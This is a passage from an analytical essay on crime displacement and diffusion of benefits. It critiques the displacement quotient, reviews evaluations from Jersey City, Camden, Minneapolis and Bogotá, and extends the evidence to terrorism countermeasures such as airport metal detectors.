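Dividing by *C* removes trends that affected the whole region. The bottom of the fraction is negative if crime fell in the protected area relative to the control. The top is positive if crime rose in the buffer relative to the control, and negative if it fell. As long as crime did fall in the protected area, the quotient has these meanings:

| Quotient | Meaning |
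|---|---|
| Above 1 | Diffusion: the buffer improved even more than the protected area |
| Between 0 and 1 | Diffusion, but smaller than the direct effect |
| 0 | No change in the buffer beyond the general trend |
| Between 0 and −1 | Displacement, but less than the measure prevented |
| −1 | Displacement cancelled the whole gain |
| Below −1 | More crime appeared in the buffer than the measure prevented, so it did net harm |

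Suppose offences in a protected area fall from 100 to 60, the buffer rises from 80 to 88, and the control stays at 1,000. Dividing each count by the control's gives a numerator of 0.088 − 0.080 = 0.008 and a denominator of 0.060 − 0.100 = −0.040, so the quotient is −0.2. The measure prevented 40 offences in the protected area, but 8 moved to the buffer, so the net reduction was 32. If the buffer includes everywhere the offenders could have gone, the quotient's size, 0.2, is also an estimate of *d*, the share of blocked attackers who switch to something else.

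The net saving comes directly from the counts:

(*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀ − *A*₁) + (*B*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀ − *B*₁).

Each bracket compares the offences that the general trend would have produced with the offences that occurred. In the example the control didn't change, so the trend made no difference. But if the control had changed by a tenth in either direction, the same counts in the other two areas would have led to very different conclusions:

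| Control afterwards | Prevented in protected area | Moved to buffer | Quotient | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 30 | 16 | −0.53 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 8 | −0.2 | 32 |
| 1,100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

When the control falls to 900 offences, the evaluator expects 72 in the buffer, so 88 is 16 more than expected. When the control rises to 1,100, the general trend explains the buffer's whole increase. An evaluator could therefore make displacement appear or disappear by changing the control, which is a good reason to choose it before seeing the results.

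The COPS Office guide includes a real case from Lancashire, in northern England, where police and their partners improved lighting and fences, enforced housing law and ran youth schemes in a poor neighbourhood. Offences fell from 207 to 110 in the neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control. That is about 131 fewer offences than expected from the control's trend, 104 in the neighbourhood and 27 in the buffer. The guide prints a quotient of 0.411, but this must be an error, because its own counts give 0.26. The benefits still spread to the buffer, though less than the printed figure implies.

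The quotient can be very misleading when the measure hasn't clearly worked. In the winter of 2004–05, police in Camden, New Jersey, put extra patrols in crime hot spots for seven weeks. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, report that during that time violent crime rose by 7.7 percent in the target area and 6.6 percent in the rest of the city, but fell by 53.8 percent in the buffer. The quotient was −108.5, which would normally mean severe displacement, even though violence in the buffer had halved. This happened because the denominator was almost zero and had the wrong sign. The percentages are consistent with a rise from 13 offences to 14 in the target area. If so, one offence fewer would have changed the quotient to about +18.

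The vehicle crime results were misleading in the opposite direction. Vehicle crime fell by 5.3 percent in the target area, 2.4 percent in the buffer and 43.6 percent in the rest of the city. The quotient was +2.3, which looks like strong diffusion, even though both areas had done much worse than the rest of the city. Ratcliffe and Breen acknowledge that evaluators shouldn't look for displacement or diffusion when the target area hasn't improved, and say they include these results for completeness. But they still treat +2.3 as a sign of diffusion when they discuss vehicle crime.

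Checking the sign of the denominator isn't enough either, because a denominator near zero can produce an extreme quotient. In the seven weeks after the patrols ended, vehicle crime was 31.6 percent below its earlier level in the target area and 30.4 percent below it in the rest of the city. That small difference technically counts as a success, but it produced a quotient of −42.5.

### Jersey City

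Most evaluators look for displacement only after finding that a measure worked, in a study designed for another purpose. An exception is a study of two police crackdowns in Jersey City, New Jersey. In *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010) describe it as the first they knew of to measure displacement as its main outcome. The archived data, *Indirect Impacts of Community Policing, Jersey City, NJ, 1997-1999*, cover individual street segments in each target area and its surroundings.

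The researchers wanted small areas with a lot of crime. The surrounding streets needed little enough crime for displaced crime to stand out, but enough for a fall to be visible too. The researchers ruled out sites enclosed by physical barriers, and preferred crimes that people commit for money because they assumed these offenders would feel pressure to continue. They chose three sites but dropped one, a burglary area, because the police carried out the plan inconsistently there. That left a street prostitution market around Cornelison Avenue and an area of drug and violent crime around Storms Avenue.

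At the prostitution site, two full-time officers patrolled and made arrests, and undercover officers ran seven operations against clients. The city fenced off a wooded area, and community groups offered drug treatment and other help. At the drug site, nine narcotics officers worked an area that previously had two. Prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 violent offenders, and police used building codes to pressure landlords and businesses.

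Each site had two buffers, one next to the target area and one farther out. To keep the crackdown from spilling into the buffers, the researchers gave officers maps and required them to justify any arrest there.

Twelve trained observers recorded what they saw on single blocks in 6,129 sessions of 20 minutes each. The sessions ran in nine monthly waves, one of them before the crackdown. Police records would have been a poor substitute, because police find more drug crime when more officers are on patrol. In Camden, for example, recorded drug offences rose by 81 percent in the target area during the patrols.

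| What observers counted | Change in target area | Change in the buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Prostitution | Down almost 70 percent in the first month | Down 38 to 64 percent, mostly statistically significant |
| Drug activity | Down 55 percent in the first month | Down 33 to 80 percent, but not statistically significant |
| Disorder at the drug site | Down 48 to 62 percent | Down 43 to 64 percent, all statistically significant |

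The buffer figures cover several periods during and after the crackdown and account for citywide trends in emergency calls. None shows an increase.

The researchers also interviewed 98 people police had arrested at the two sites, and an ethnographer spent time around the prostitution market. Only three prostitutes (9.7 percent) and six of the 51 people arrested at the drug site reported moving their activities elsewhere. Most offenders lived near where they worked and felt safer among people they knew. One prostitute said that in a familiar area she could find somebody if she needed help. Those arrested at the drug site expected violence if they tried to sell on another group's territory.

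Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues conclude in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2026, a reprint of their 2006 paper on the study) that diffusion is the most likely result of focused efforts like these. The case against displacement around the corner is strong, because the observations and interviews agree and the researchers chose sites where they had a good chance of seeing displacement. Crime also fell in the buffers, but the reason is less certain. Offenders didn't know where the crackdown ended, so some may well have become cautious on nearby streets. The police also took a number of offenders off the streets for long periods, and some of them had probably been working in the buffers. The researchers offer both explanations, but only the first would apply to a defence that arrests nobody.

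The study also had no control areas, because Jersey City had no suitable ones and more observers would have cost too much. It used citywide emergency calls for comparison instead, although calls from the public and observers' counts measure different things. Observers made only one wave of observations before the crackdown, so if that month was unusually busy, every later month would have looked like an improvement. The researchers chose one site partly for its violence, but observers could not measure violent crime reliably.

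The offenders' reasons for staying were also very local. A street dealer needs regular customers and protection from rivals. Someone who attacks computer networks needs neither and can reach targets in other countries from the same desk, so they may not be as reluctant to move.

### Misplaced buffers and contaminated controls

Displaced crime may spread unevenly around the protected area. Ratcliffe and Breen note that a river, a busy road or a gang boundary may keep offenders from moving in one direction, while an offender from one housing project may cross an industrial district to reach another. If the buffer, the surrounding area checked for displaced crime, is too large, it includes many unrelated offences that hide the displaced ones. If it is too small, displaced offences may fall in the control area instead. To set the buffer for Camden, Ratcliffe and Breen asked police officers how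 far a displaced offender would travel and then adjusted the boundary for the river, marshes and a park, but they did not test other buffers.

Displacement and diffusion can also occur together. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) note in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* that crime may move to one side of a targeted area and fall on others, but that evaluators usually report a single total for the whole surrounding ring. If ten offences move north of a guarded area and offenders grow cautious and commit ten fewer to the south, the total doesn't change.

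All these errors tend to make crime in the buffer appear unchanged, which an evaluator can easily mistake for no displacement. One way to detect them is to repeat the analysis with buffers of different sizes and examine each direction separately. If the result changes a lot, it depends too much on the choice of boundary.

If a measure also changes crime in the control area, the evaluation can be badly wrong. Suppose that offences in a protected area fall from 100 to 60, and all 40 move to a control area of the same size, which rises from 100 to 140. The measure has prevented nothing. But the evaluator assumes that the protected area would also have risen to 140 without the measure, and so credits it with preventing 80 offences. Diffusion causes the opposite mistake. If the measure makes offenders cautious everywhere and both areas fall from 100 to 60, it has prevented 80 offences, but the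 evaluator concludes that it prevented none.

The usual sign of contamination is a control that departs from its past trend just when the measure begins. A second control much farther away can help show whether something else caused the change. An evaluator who doubts every control can compare the protected targets with their own past, as Gonzalez-Navarro did in Mexico. A well-publicised measure that affects suppliers or computer users worldwide may leave no control untouched.

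### Too few offences

An evaluator may choose every area well and still have too few offences to detect displacement. Weisburd and Green had this problem in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which revisited a large experiment in Minneapolis. In that experiment, researchers randomly assigned extra police patrols to half of 110 crime hot spots, most about a block long. Calls to the police about crime fell by 19 percent at the patrolled hot spots and by 6 percent at the others.

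Weisburd and Green looked for displacement in the two blocks around each of the 13 patrolled hot spots where calls had fallen significantly. They also checked around seven hot spots that had improved without extra patrols. Their improvement suggests that several of the 13 might have improved anyway. The areas around nine of these 20 hot spots overlapped with another's, because the experiment's designers had spaced the sites to keep patrols apart and had not allowed for displaced crime.

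The size of the call counts was an even bigger obstacle. At one hot spot, a change of 49 calls was enough to be statistically significant, but the surrounding blocks had 1,116 calls in a year. If all 49 had moved there, the total would have risen by only about 4 percent. Even if calls occur independently, the difference between two yearly totals of that size has a standard error of about 47, so complete displacement would have looked like normal variation between years. Weisburd and Green warn that studies of hot spots may be biased towards finding no displacement.

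The same calculation gives wide margins of error for the worked example. If offences occur independently, the standard error of the change in the buffer is the square root of 80 + 88, or about 13. The measured increase of 8 is consistent with anything from a fall of about 18 to a rise of about 34, which would offset most of the 40 offences prevented. The net saving of 32 has a standard error of about 18, so it is not clearly different from zero. Both standard errors would be larger if they allowed for error in the trend estimated from the control.

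An evaluator can't see any of this from the quotient. In *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, Wheeler (2018) concludes that the quotient can't be given confidence intervals and proposes a different statistic, the weighted displacement difference. It adds the changes in the protected area and the buffer, then subtracts the changes in a matched control for each. Because the result is a number of offences rather than a ratio, it has a standard error and doesn't become extremely large when crime in the protected area barely changes.

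Real uncertainty is probably greater still, because offences are not independent, and one active burglar can commit a whole cluster of them. Bowers and colleagues doubled their standard errors for this kind of reason. If evaluators report only that they found "no significant displacement", readers can't tell whether crime stayed put or the study was too small, and this problem becomes extreme for attacks too rare to count. Reporting a margin of error makes low power easy to recognise, because an underpowered study's range will include both substantial displacement and substantial diffusion.

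### Offences that nobody counted

Evaluators most often look for displacement to other places. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations, which included 572 checks for displacement. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's breakdown, 47 percent of those checks concerned another place, 24 percent another type of crime, 14 percent another target, 9 percent another method and 5 percent another time. Checking a nearby street is easy because police already record where crimes happen. Evaluators can detect a change of method only if somebody recorded how each crime was committed, and either thought of the new method in advance or at least left room for it in the records.

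Jersey City shows what counts alone can miss. In interviews, prostitutes told the researchers that they had begun arranging dates with clients in advance to stay off the street. Observers would therefore have recorded fewer prostitution events in both the target area and the buffers. So some of the apparent prevention and diffusion may have been displacement to a method the observers couldn't see. The researchers thought these more complicated arrangements might still reduce total prostitution, which is plausible, but they had no count of it.

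Offenders can also take time to change methods. Bowers, Johnson and Alex Hirschfield found that after a scheme restricted access to the backs of houses, burglars increasingly got in through the front or by other routes, though not immediately. Burglary still fell substantially overall. According to the COPS Office, most evaluations follow a measure for less than two years. That may be long enough to detect burglars switching to the front door, but too short to detect a switch that requires learning a new skill.

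Displacement may not show up in an evaluator's main figures if they don't cover the crime or method people switch to. The best protection is to measure an outcome that includes every method, such as the total number of suicides in the British gas case. Interviews with offenders can reveal changes that nobody expected. An unexplained rise in a related crime is weaker evidence of displacement, because it may have other causes.

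Even a complete count of offences doesn't measure how serious they are. The COPS Office recommends comparing the severity and harm of the displaced offences as well as their number, since a neighbourhood where armed robberies replace burglaries may be worse off even with fewer crimes. In the worked example, the eight displaced offences would cancel the benefit of preventing 40 if each did five times as much harm as a prevented offence.

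## How often crime moves: reviews and large trials

Most evaluations are too small to show by themselves whether crime moved, so several teams of criminologists have reviewed them together. In one of the most comprehensive reviews, Guerette and Bowers started with more than 200 evaluations of situational prevention and found 102 with some evidence on displacement or diffusion. Some of these covered several surrounding areas or types of crime, so the 102 evaluations included 574 separate checks. Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26 percent of the checks and of diffusion in 27 percent.

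### Place against everything else

Those totals hide a large difference between forms of displacement. The COPS Office guide gives this breakdown, which adds up to 572 checks:

| What might have changed | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
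| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Diffusion was about as common as displacement overall only because of the checks for crime moving between places. The other 300 checks found displacement 84 times (28 percent) and diffusion 52 times (17 percent), and displacement was more common for every form they covered. The guide's conclusion that diffusion is just as likely as displacement, and sometimes more likely, is therefore fair only for crime moving between places.

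Evaluators may have contributed to this difference, because someone checking whether burglars have turned to robbery is looking for a rise in robbery and may not credit the burglary scheme with a fall. The difference also makes sense given how deterrence spreads. Burglars can easily overestimate how many streets a scheme covers, but a burglar who meets a stronger front door has less reason to believe that the owner has strengthened the windows too.

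An attacker stopped by synthesis screening would have to change supplier, material or plan. The figures for target and method therefore seem closer to that case than the figures for place, but they rest on much less evidence. Only 49 checks concerned method, so even if all were independent, the 22 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The ranking of the five forms, with time first and method last, could easily be due to chance.

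### What the 26 percent measures

The 26 percent is the share of checks that found displacement. It isn't an estimate of *d*, the share of blocked offenders who switch to something else. If a scheme blocked 100 burglaries, a reviewer could count one case of displacement whether five of them moved or all 100 did.

The standard for counting a case was also low. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the studies had designs too weak to support a confident answer, and a few reported displacement or diffusion without giving data. The Center therefore recommends using the percentages only as a general guide.

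Only 13 of the 102 evaluations had the figures needed to compare crime that moved to another place with crime prevented. In those 13, less crime moved than was prevented on average, so the measures still did some good. This is the review's most useful result for estimating *d* because it suggests that *d* is usually below one, but it comes from few evaluations and covers only movement from place to place.

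Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions by counting studies. The COPS Office reports that John Eck reviewed 33 studies in 1993 and found little or no displacement in 91 percent of them and substantial displacement in the other three. Hesseling found no displacement in 40 percent of his 55 studies. The two findings are closer than these figures suggest, because Eck counted displacement as "little" whenever it was smaller than the gain, even if it offset nine tenths of the benefit.

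The guide also describes an evaluation of the New Deal for Communities, a British programme for poor neighbourhoods. Among 383 buffer areas, 23 percent showed diffusion, 2 percent showed displacement and 75 percent showed neither. This is encouraging, but a programme that improves a whole neighbourhood may also change the lives of people who would otherwise have offended. A lock or a screening rule doesn't do that, so displacement may be more common with those measures.

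All these figures could also be too low. The COPS Office points out that offenders may move to a jurisdiction whose data the evaluator can't obtain, or switch to crimes that are hard to detect or that victims seldom report, such as internet fraud and shoplifting.

### Pooling the police studies

Guerette and Bowers left out operations that relied mainly on police tactics. Bowers and colleagues reviewed those separately in 2011 and found 44 studies of policing focused on small areas, most of them American or British. Sixteen reported crime counts from before and after the policing in a protected area, a buffer and a control area, so the reviewers could pool the results instead of only counting how many studies reached each finding.

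Bowers and colleagues measured the effect in each area with an odds ratio, which divides the number of offences expected from the control area's trend by the number that occurred. A ratio of 1 means no effect, a ratio above 1 means less crime than expected, and a ratio below 1 in the buffer suggests displacement. Since many studies reported several results, they pooled the studies twice, first using the most favourable result from each and then the least favourable.

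| Results used | Protected areas | Buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 1.39 (28 percent fewer offences than expected) | 1.14 (12 percent fewer) |
| Least favourable | 1.15 (13 percent fewer) | 1.04 (4 percent fewer) |

Only the 4 percent fall could plausibly be due to chance. Its confidence interval ran from 0.95 to 1.13, which corresponds to a range from about 5 percent more crime than expected to 12 percent less.

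That range is less reassuring than it looks, because the buffer around a protected area can contain much more crime than the area itself. If the buffer had two and a half times as many offences, a 5 percent rise there would cancel a 13 percent fall in the protected area. So the least favourable results don't rule out complete displacement, although it is unlikely to be what happens on average.

The effect on the buffers seemed to depend on the kind of policing. Where officers tried to solve the problem behind repeated offences, or worked closely with residents, crime fell in the buffers as well as in the protected areas, though the fall in the buffers could have been chance. Where police mainly added patrols or officers, crime in the buffers didn't change overall. Bowers and colleagues couldn't rule out that arrests had reduced crime in both places by removing offenders. They thought this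 unlikely to be the main reason, because evaluations of locks and other physical measures, which seldom rely on arrests, had produced similar results.

Studies of small areas may miss crime that has moved farther away. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep, Weisburd and colleagues, 2014) therefore looked at measures covering medium-sized and large areas. It found 43 studies and pooled 20 of them. Crime fell significantly in the protected areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall. None of the 43 studies assigned areas at random, and a large area has so many other offences that a modest shift is hard to detect. The result makes massive displacement less likely, but it can't show that *d* was zero.

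The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which keeps online maps of research on development and public policy, gives the reviews by Bowers and colleagues and by Telep and colleagues a confidence rating of "Low". The rating concerns how a review was done, and the review's findings may still be right.

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of the policing reviews. It covers 65 studies, 27 of them randomised, with 78 tests of extra police attention to small high-crime places. There were noteworthy reductions in crime in 62 of the tests. The pooled effect was small but statistically significant, and it was smaller among the randomised trials. In the tests that measured crime nearby, the benefits were more likely to spread to surrounding areas than crime was to move there.

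However, only 46 of the 78 tests included that check, mostly in the blocks just outside the hot spot. Fifty-one of the 65 studies came from the United States. The reviews also share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used new data. For example, Bowers and Braga both include the Jersey City study of prostitution and drug markets.

### Fifty-five percent and ninety-one percent

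CREST's review was broader, covering peer-reviewed studies up to March 2021 of any measure meant to deter crime. Of 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55 percent) found some. Of 33 that tried to measure diffusion, 30 (91 percent) found some. CREST tells practitioners that diffusion is therefore more likely than displacement.

Those two shares describe different groups of studies, so they don't support that conclusion. Displacement is the standard objection to a prevention scheme, so careful evaluators check for it whatever the data look like. Evaluators often consider diffusion only after noticing that crime has fallen nearby, as happened in the early cases that gave the idea its name. Studies selected this way will nearly always report diffusion.

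The 44 policing studies that Bowers and colleagues collected show how large this effect can be. Of the 21 studies with a finding on diffusion, 19 (90 percent) reported it and two reported none. The other 23 had no finding on diffusion, mostly because nobody had examined it. Across all 44 studies, 19 reported diffusion and nearly as many, 17, reported displacement.

A similar calculation puts limits on CREST's figures. Suppose that all 33 studies of diffusion, 30 of which found it, were among the 69 studies of displacement. If none of the other 36 would have found diffusion, the true share is 30 out of 69, or 43 percent, which is lower than the share for displacement. If all 36 would have found it, the share is 66 out of 69, or 96 percent. CREST's counts don't show where in that range the true share lies. They also count a trace of displacement the same as a complete shift.

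CREST's 55 percent is compatible with the 26 percent in Guerette and Bowers. CREST counted studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted checks, and a study with several checks has several chances to find displacement. With three independent checks, each with a 26 percent chance of finding displacement, a study would find it at least once about 59 percent of the time.

In CREST's review, 28 of the 38 studies found that crime had moved to another place, and half of those concerned surveillance, mainly police patrols. Some studies also found displacement with cameras, better lighting, and gates and locks. Patrols tended to shift crime to other times when offenders thought the extra police would soon leave. CREST doesn't say how many studies of each measure found no displacement, so we can't conclude from these numbers that patrols displace more crime than locks do. Researchers may have studied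 patrols more often.

The other forms were rare in CREST's collection. Burglars changed their methods in two studies of stronger doors and similar measures, and pirates changed theirs after ships and sea areas became better guarded. After one property-marking scheme, burglary of homes fell while burglary of businesses rose. In another case, vehicle theft, robbery, bicycle theft and theft from people all increased after homes received security devices. Target hardening can thus produce the kinds of switch that evaluators look for least often. CREST calls this lack of attention an important gap for crimes such as terrorism, in which the choice of target and method matters so much.

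### Bogotá

The best evidence against the optimistic reviews comes from Colombia. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, argue that earlier trials of hot spots policing were too small to show whether it displaces crime. The median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and no trial of that size could rule out large harmful effects on nearby streets.

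In 2016 a new city government in Bogotá agreed to a much bigger test. The researchers and police chose 1,919 street segments with moderate to high crime, each running from one intersection to the next. For eight months, 756 of these, picked at random, received 77 minutes of patrol a day on top of the usual 92. Two months after the patrols began, the city also sent contractors to repair lights and clear rubbish on 201 randomly chosen segments. Some segments received both measures and some received neither. The city hired no new police, so the extra patrol time came from other streets, but there were so many of these that each lost only about a minute a day.

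Many untreated streets lay close to treated ones, so randomisation alone didn't prevent contaminated controls. Blattman and colleagues divided the untreated streets into three groups: within 250 metres of a treated street, between 250 and 500 metres, and farther away. They looked for displacement in the near groups and used unaffected, more distant streets for comparison. They also simulated the random draw many times to see how large a difference chance would produce in such a dense street network. With 77,848 street segments within 250 metres, they could detect an average change of 0.02 standard deviations, whereas a trial of the usual size could miss a change of 0.4 or 0.5.

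The table gives their citywide estimates from the 2018 revision of the paper, which add the changes on treated streets to the changes nearby.

| Crimes reported to police over eight months | Estimated change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Property crime | +1,384 | Statistically significant at the 90 percent level |
| Violent crime | −369 | Not statistically significant |
| All crime | About +1,000, or 2.6 percent | The 90 percent interval includes zero but excludes a fall of more than 1 or 2 percent |

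The violent crimes include homicides and sexual assaults, which fell by an estimated 86, or 7 percent. That could also be chance.

Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a lasting motive, such as theft, are more likely to move than crimes of passion. This fits what is known about Bogotá, where the mayor's office attributed 81 percent of homicides in 2015 to fights and 12 percent to contract killings.

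They also cite several studies from outside the United States. In Mexico, drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. In India, drunk drivers took other routes to avoid police checkpoints. A large trial in Medellín, Colombia, found small direct effects and no clear overall benefit to nearby streets.

### How much Bogotá proves

If 1,384 more property crimes occurred in the city, displacement from the treated streets could explain only a small part of them, unless thieves committed many more crimes after moving. A measure can displace only the crimes it blocks, and the extra patrols blocked very few. The researchers' main estimate was that the programme prevented fewer than one reported crime on the treated streets over the eight months. Their highest estimate was about 100, on streets that received both patrols and city services.

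The effect on each street was also tiny: 1,384 extra crimes across 77,848 nearby segments is about one for every 56 segments in eight months. The trial was large enough to detect such a small change, but across so many streets, a slight error in the comparison between near and distant streets would also add up to a large number of crimes. The total for all crime is compatible with no change, and the increase in property crime was significant only by a lenient test.

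Blattman and colleagues can limit the possible fall in total crime more firmly than the possible rise. Strong diffusion, which earlier reviews might lead one to expect, should have reduced total crime noticeably, but they can exclude a fall of more than 1 or 2 percent, or roughly 400 to 800 of some 39,000 crimes. Bogotá is therefore better evidence against widespread diffusion than for widespread displacement.

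The explanation about motives is plausible but less certain than either result. The researchers didn't measure motives and used the type of crime, property or violent, as a proxy. The fall in violence wasn't statistically significant, so it might be zero. Car theft in the Medellín trial is also a counterexample, because it fell both on the targeted streets and near them, even though people who steal cars for money have a lasting motive. A separate trial in Bogotá published the number of arrests at particular places, and reports of economically motivated crimes fell there, while reports of crimes of passion did not. So offenders motivated by money do respond to risk, and results may differ between places because some offer them better alternatives.

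### The criminologists' reply

Criminologists have mostly added the trial to the existing evidence instead of treating it as a refutation. Braga and colleagues list it among the critics' work and describe the displacement it found as modest. They included it in the studies they pooled, and the combined result still favoured diffusion. Three years later, EUCPN told European practitioners that diffusion, together with offenders giving up, generally outweighs displacement.

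Blattman and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They accept that earlier evidence, on balance, favours diffusion. By their count, six of the nine higher-quality studies with more than 15 control places reported diffusion, and three reported harmful effects nearby. But they argue that the pooled intervals are much too narrow, because each small study could have missed a large effect in either direction. This is a serious objection, and adding Bogotá to an average as one study among dozens doesn't answer it.

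The two sides may also be describing different treatments. Many American programmes sent police to raid drug houses or to address whatever made a place attractive to offenders, while Bogotá mostly increased its regular patrols. Bowers and colleagues had found that extra manpower produced no overall change in surrounding areas, and that problem-solving looked more promising. In Bogotá, the streets that received both patrols and city services did best, with 57 percent fewer reported crimes. This suggests that a strong measure applied to a few places may achieve more than a weak one applied to many.

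American results may also fail to transfer to other countries, but Blattman and colleagues mention that round-the-clock police in parts of London and Buenos Aires produced no sign of displacement. Those officers stayed in one place all day, which police in Bogotá seldom did.

The argument has since extended to newer policies such as weapon ban zones, where people may not carry knives or other weapons. *Then they simply go somewhere else* (2026), a July study in the *European Journal of Criminology*, attributes the zones' popularity to their symbolic effect on the public and the ease of introducing them. Berlin set up three in February 2025. According to *Police: Fewer knife attacks in Berlin's ban zones*, on the city's website, knife attacks in the zones fell by between 25 and 45 percent that year. Recorded crime in the whole city fell only slightly, so the zones may have worked. But counts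 from inside the zones don't show how many attacks happened a few streets away, which is what critics had asked about.

### From street crime to mass harm

For ordinary crime, these reviews justify initially assuming that *d* is well below one. The few direct figures are consistent with this. Gonzalez-Navarro estimated 18 percent for Mexican car theft, and about a tenth of the people interviewed in Jersey City said they had moved their activities. When Bennett and Wright interviewed British burglars in the early 1980s, 43 percent said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them. A starting range from one tenth to one half seems reasonable, though displacement of property crime can sometimes be higher, as in Bogotá.

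A planned attack meant to kill many people differs from these crimes in ways that mostly raise *d*. The COPS Office says that offenders prefer places, targets and methods they already know, and that highly motivated offenders are more likely to learn new skills. Someone who spends months preparing an attack also has time to learn them. The office cautions that much of this theory remains untested, including the claim that displaced crime stays nearby.

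EUCPN warns that findings from neighbouring streets may not apply across regions or countries, because organised groups have money, experience and international networks that help them get around local obstacles. Its example is human traffickers, who have invested so much that they are more likely to find another route than to stop. A well-funded group planning an attack would probably resemble the traffickers more than the burglars. A lone attacker with few skills might give up at the first serious obstacle.

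The evidence on diffusion applies even less well to catastrophic attacks. Most of it concerns offenders who misjudge how large an area a patrol or scheme covers. When Guerette and Bowers looked at changes of method, the closest equivalent to switching from one kind of attack to another, they found diffusion in only six of 49 checks. An analyst should probably assume that a defence against catastrophic attacks will produce no diffusion unless there is a specific reason to expect it.

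Street crime is also common enough for average rates to be useful. If a quarter of 1,000 blocked burglars switch, a city will see about 250 more burglaries elsewhere. If only one person is planning a catastrophe, the same rate means a one in four chance that the blocked attacker tries something else. Nobody can observe that rate from a single case, and an attack could still happen even if the defence was well worth having.

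It therefore makes more sense to carry over a range than a single number. Suppose *d* is between 0.25, near the middle of the range for ordinary crime, and a deliberately pessimistic 0.75. If the alternative attack has the same expected harm as the blocked one, the defence keeps three quarters of its benefit at the low end of the range and one quarter at the high end. If the alternative is twice as harmful, the defence keeps half its benefit at the low end, but at the high end it causes a net loss half as large as the benefit it would have had without displacement. Better evidence about committed attackers could narrow the range for *d*, but we can't estimate the harm of the alternative from reviews of ordinary crime.

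## What happened when terrorists' targets were hardened

Airport security is the best-known test of how organised, committed attackers respond to a new defence. Hijacking became common at the end of the 1960s. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, count 39 attempts on flights from American airports in 1969 and 64 on flights from other countries in 1970. American airports installed metal detectors on 5 January 1973. In early February, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and the Federal Aviation Administration required police officers at every passenger checkpoint. There were only two attempts on flights from American airports in 1973.

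Eleven hijackings took place from 1973 to 1976. The economist William Landes estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more without the new screening and with the chance of capture unchanged from 1972. Researchers broadly agree that the 1973 measures reduced hijacking, but they disagree about whether the attackers turned to other kinds of attack.

### Modelling different attacks together

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for movement between methods of attack. They worked with transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve more than one country, and used the number of attacks of each type in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. They modelled these counts together, so that the number of kidnappings in one quarter, for example, could help to predict the number of hijackings in the next. A simplified version with two types of attack would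 predict hijackings like this:

*H*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *H*ₜ₋₁ + *c* × *K*ₜ₋₁ + *m* × *D*ₜ

*H* is the number of hijackings in quarter *t*, *K* is the number of other hostage-takings, and *D* is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterwards, so *m* is the immediate change in hijackings when the detectors arrived, after allowing for recent attacks of both types. A matching equation for other hostage-takings has its own *m*. If *m* is negative for hijackings and positive for other hostage-takings, attackers may have switched from one to the other.

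The change can also build up over time, because each quarter's count affects the next. If *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0, an immediate fall of 4 hijackings a quarter eventually becomes a fall of 8.

Enders and Sandler found that the metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Stronger security at American embassies made barricade missions less common but, in the long run, made assassinations more common. In *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) describe this as a shift from embassy grounds to diplomats outside them. They also argue that kidnapping was a natural substitute for hijacking, since both could bring a ransom, the release of prisoners and a great deal of publicity. In Cornish and Clarke's terms,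 the two crimes had similar choice-structuring properties.

Unlike most evaluations of street crime, this approach can detect a change of method anywhere in the world. Its main weakness is that it has no control group. Only 20 quarters of data come before the metal detectors, and if kidnapping was becoming more common in the 1970s for other reasons, the estimated effect of airport security could include some of that increase. Including earlier attacks in the model's equations reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

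### What the pooled figures mean

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a measure against it with at least moderate rigour. Five of the seven covered airport security. The reviewers extracted each estimated change in the number of attacks and averaged them:

| Attacks after airport security increased | Average change per period | 95 percent interval |
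|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| All results together | −1.0 | −2.9 to +1.0 |

The averages of 6.3 hijackings prevented and 6.8 additional attacks of other kinds can't be compared to show that displacement cancelled the whole gain. One of the five studies used monthly counts of attacks and the others used quarterly counts. Each average also combines results for different outcomes, some of which overlap, since an assassination may also be counted as an attack that killed somebody. The overall figure depends partly on how many results of each type the researchers published. If one of them had reported two more estimates for hijackings, the overall figure would probably have been lower, even though the attacks themselves were the same.

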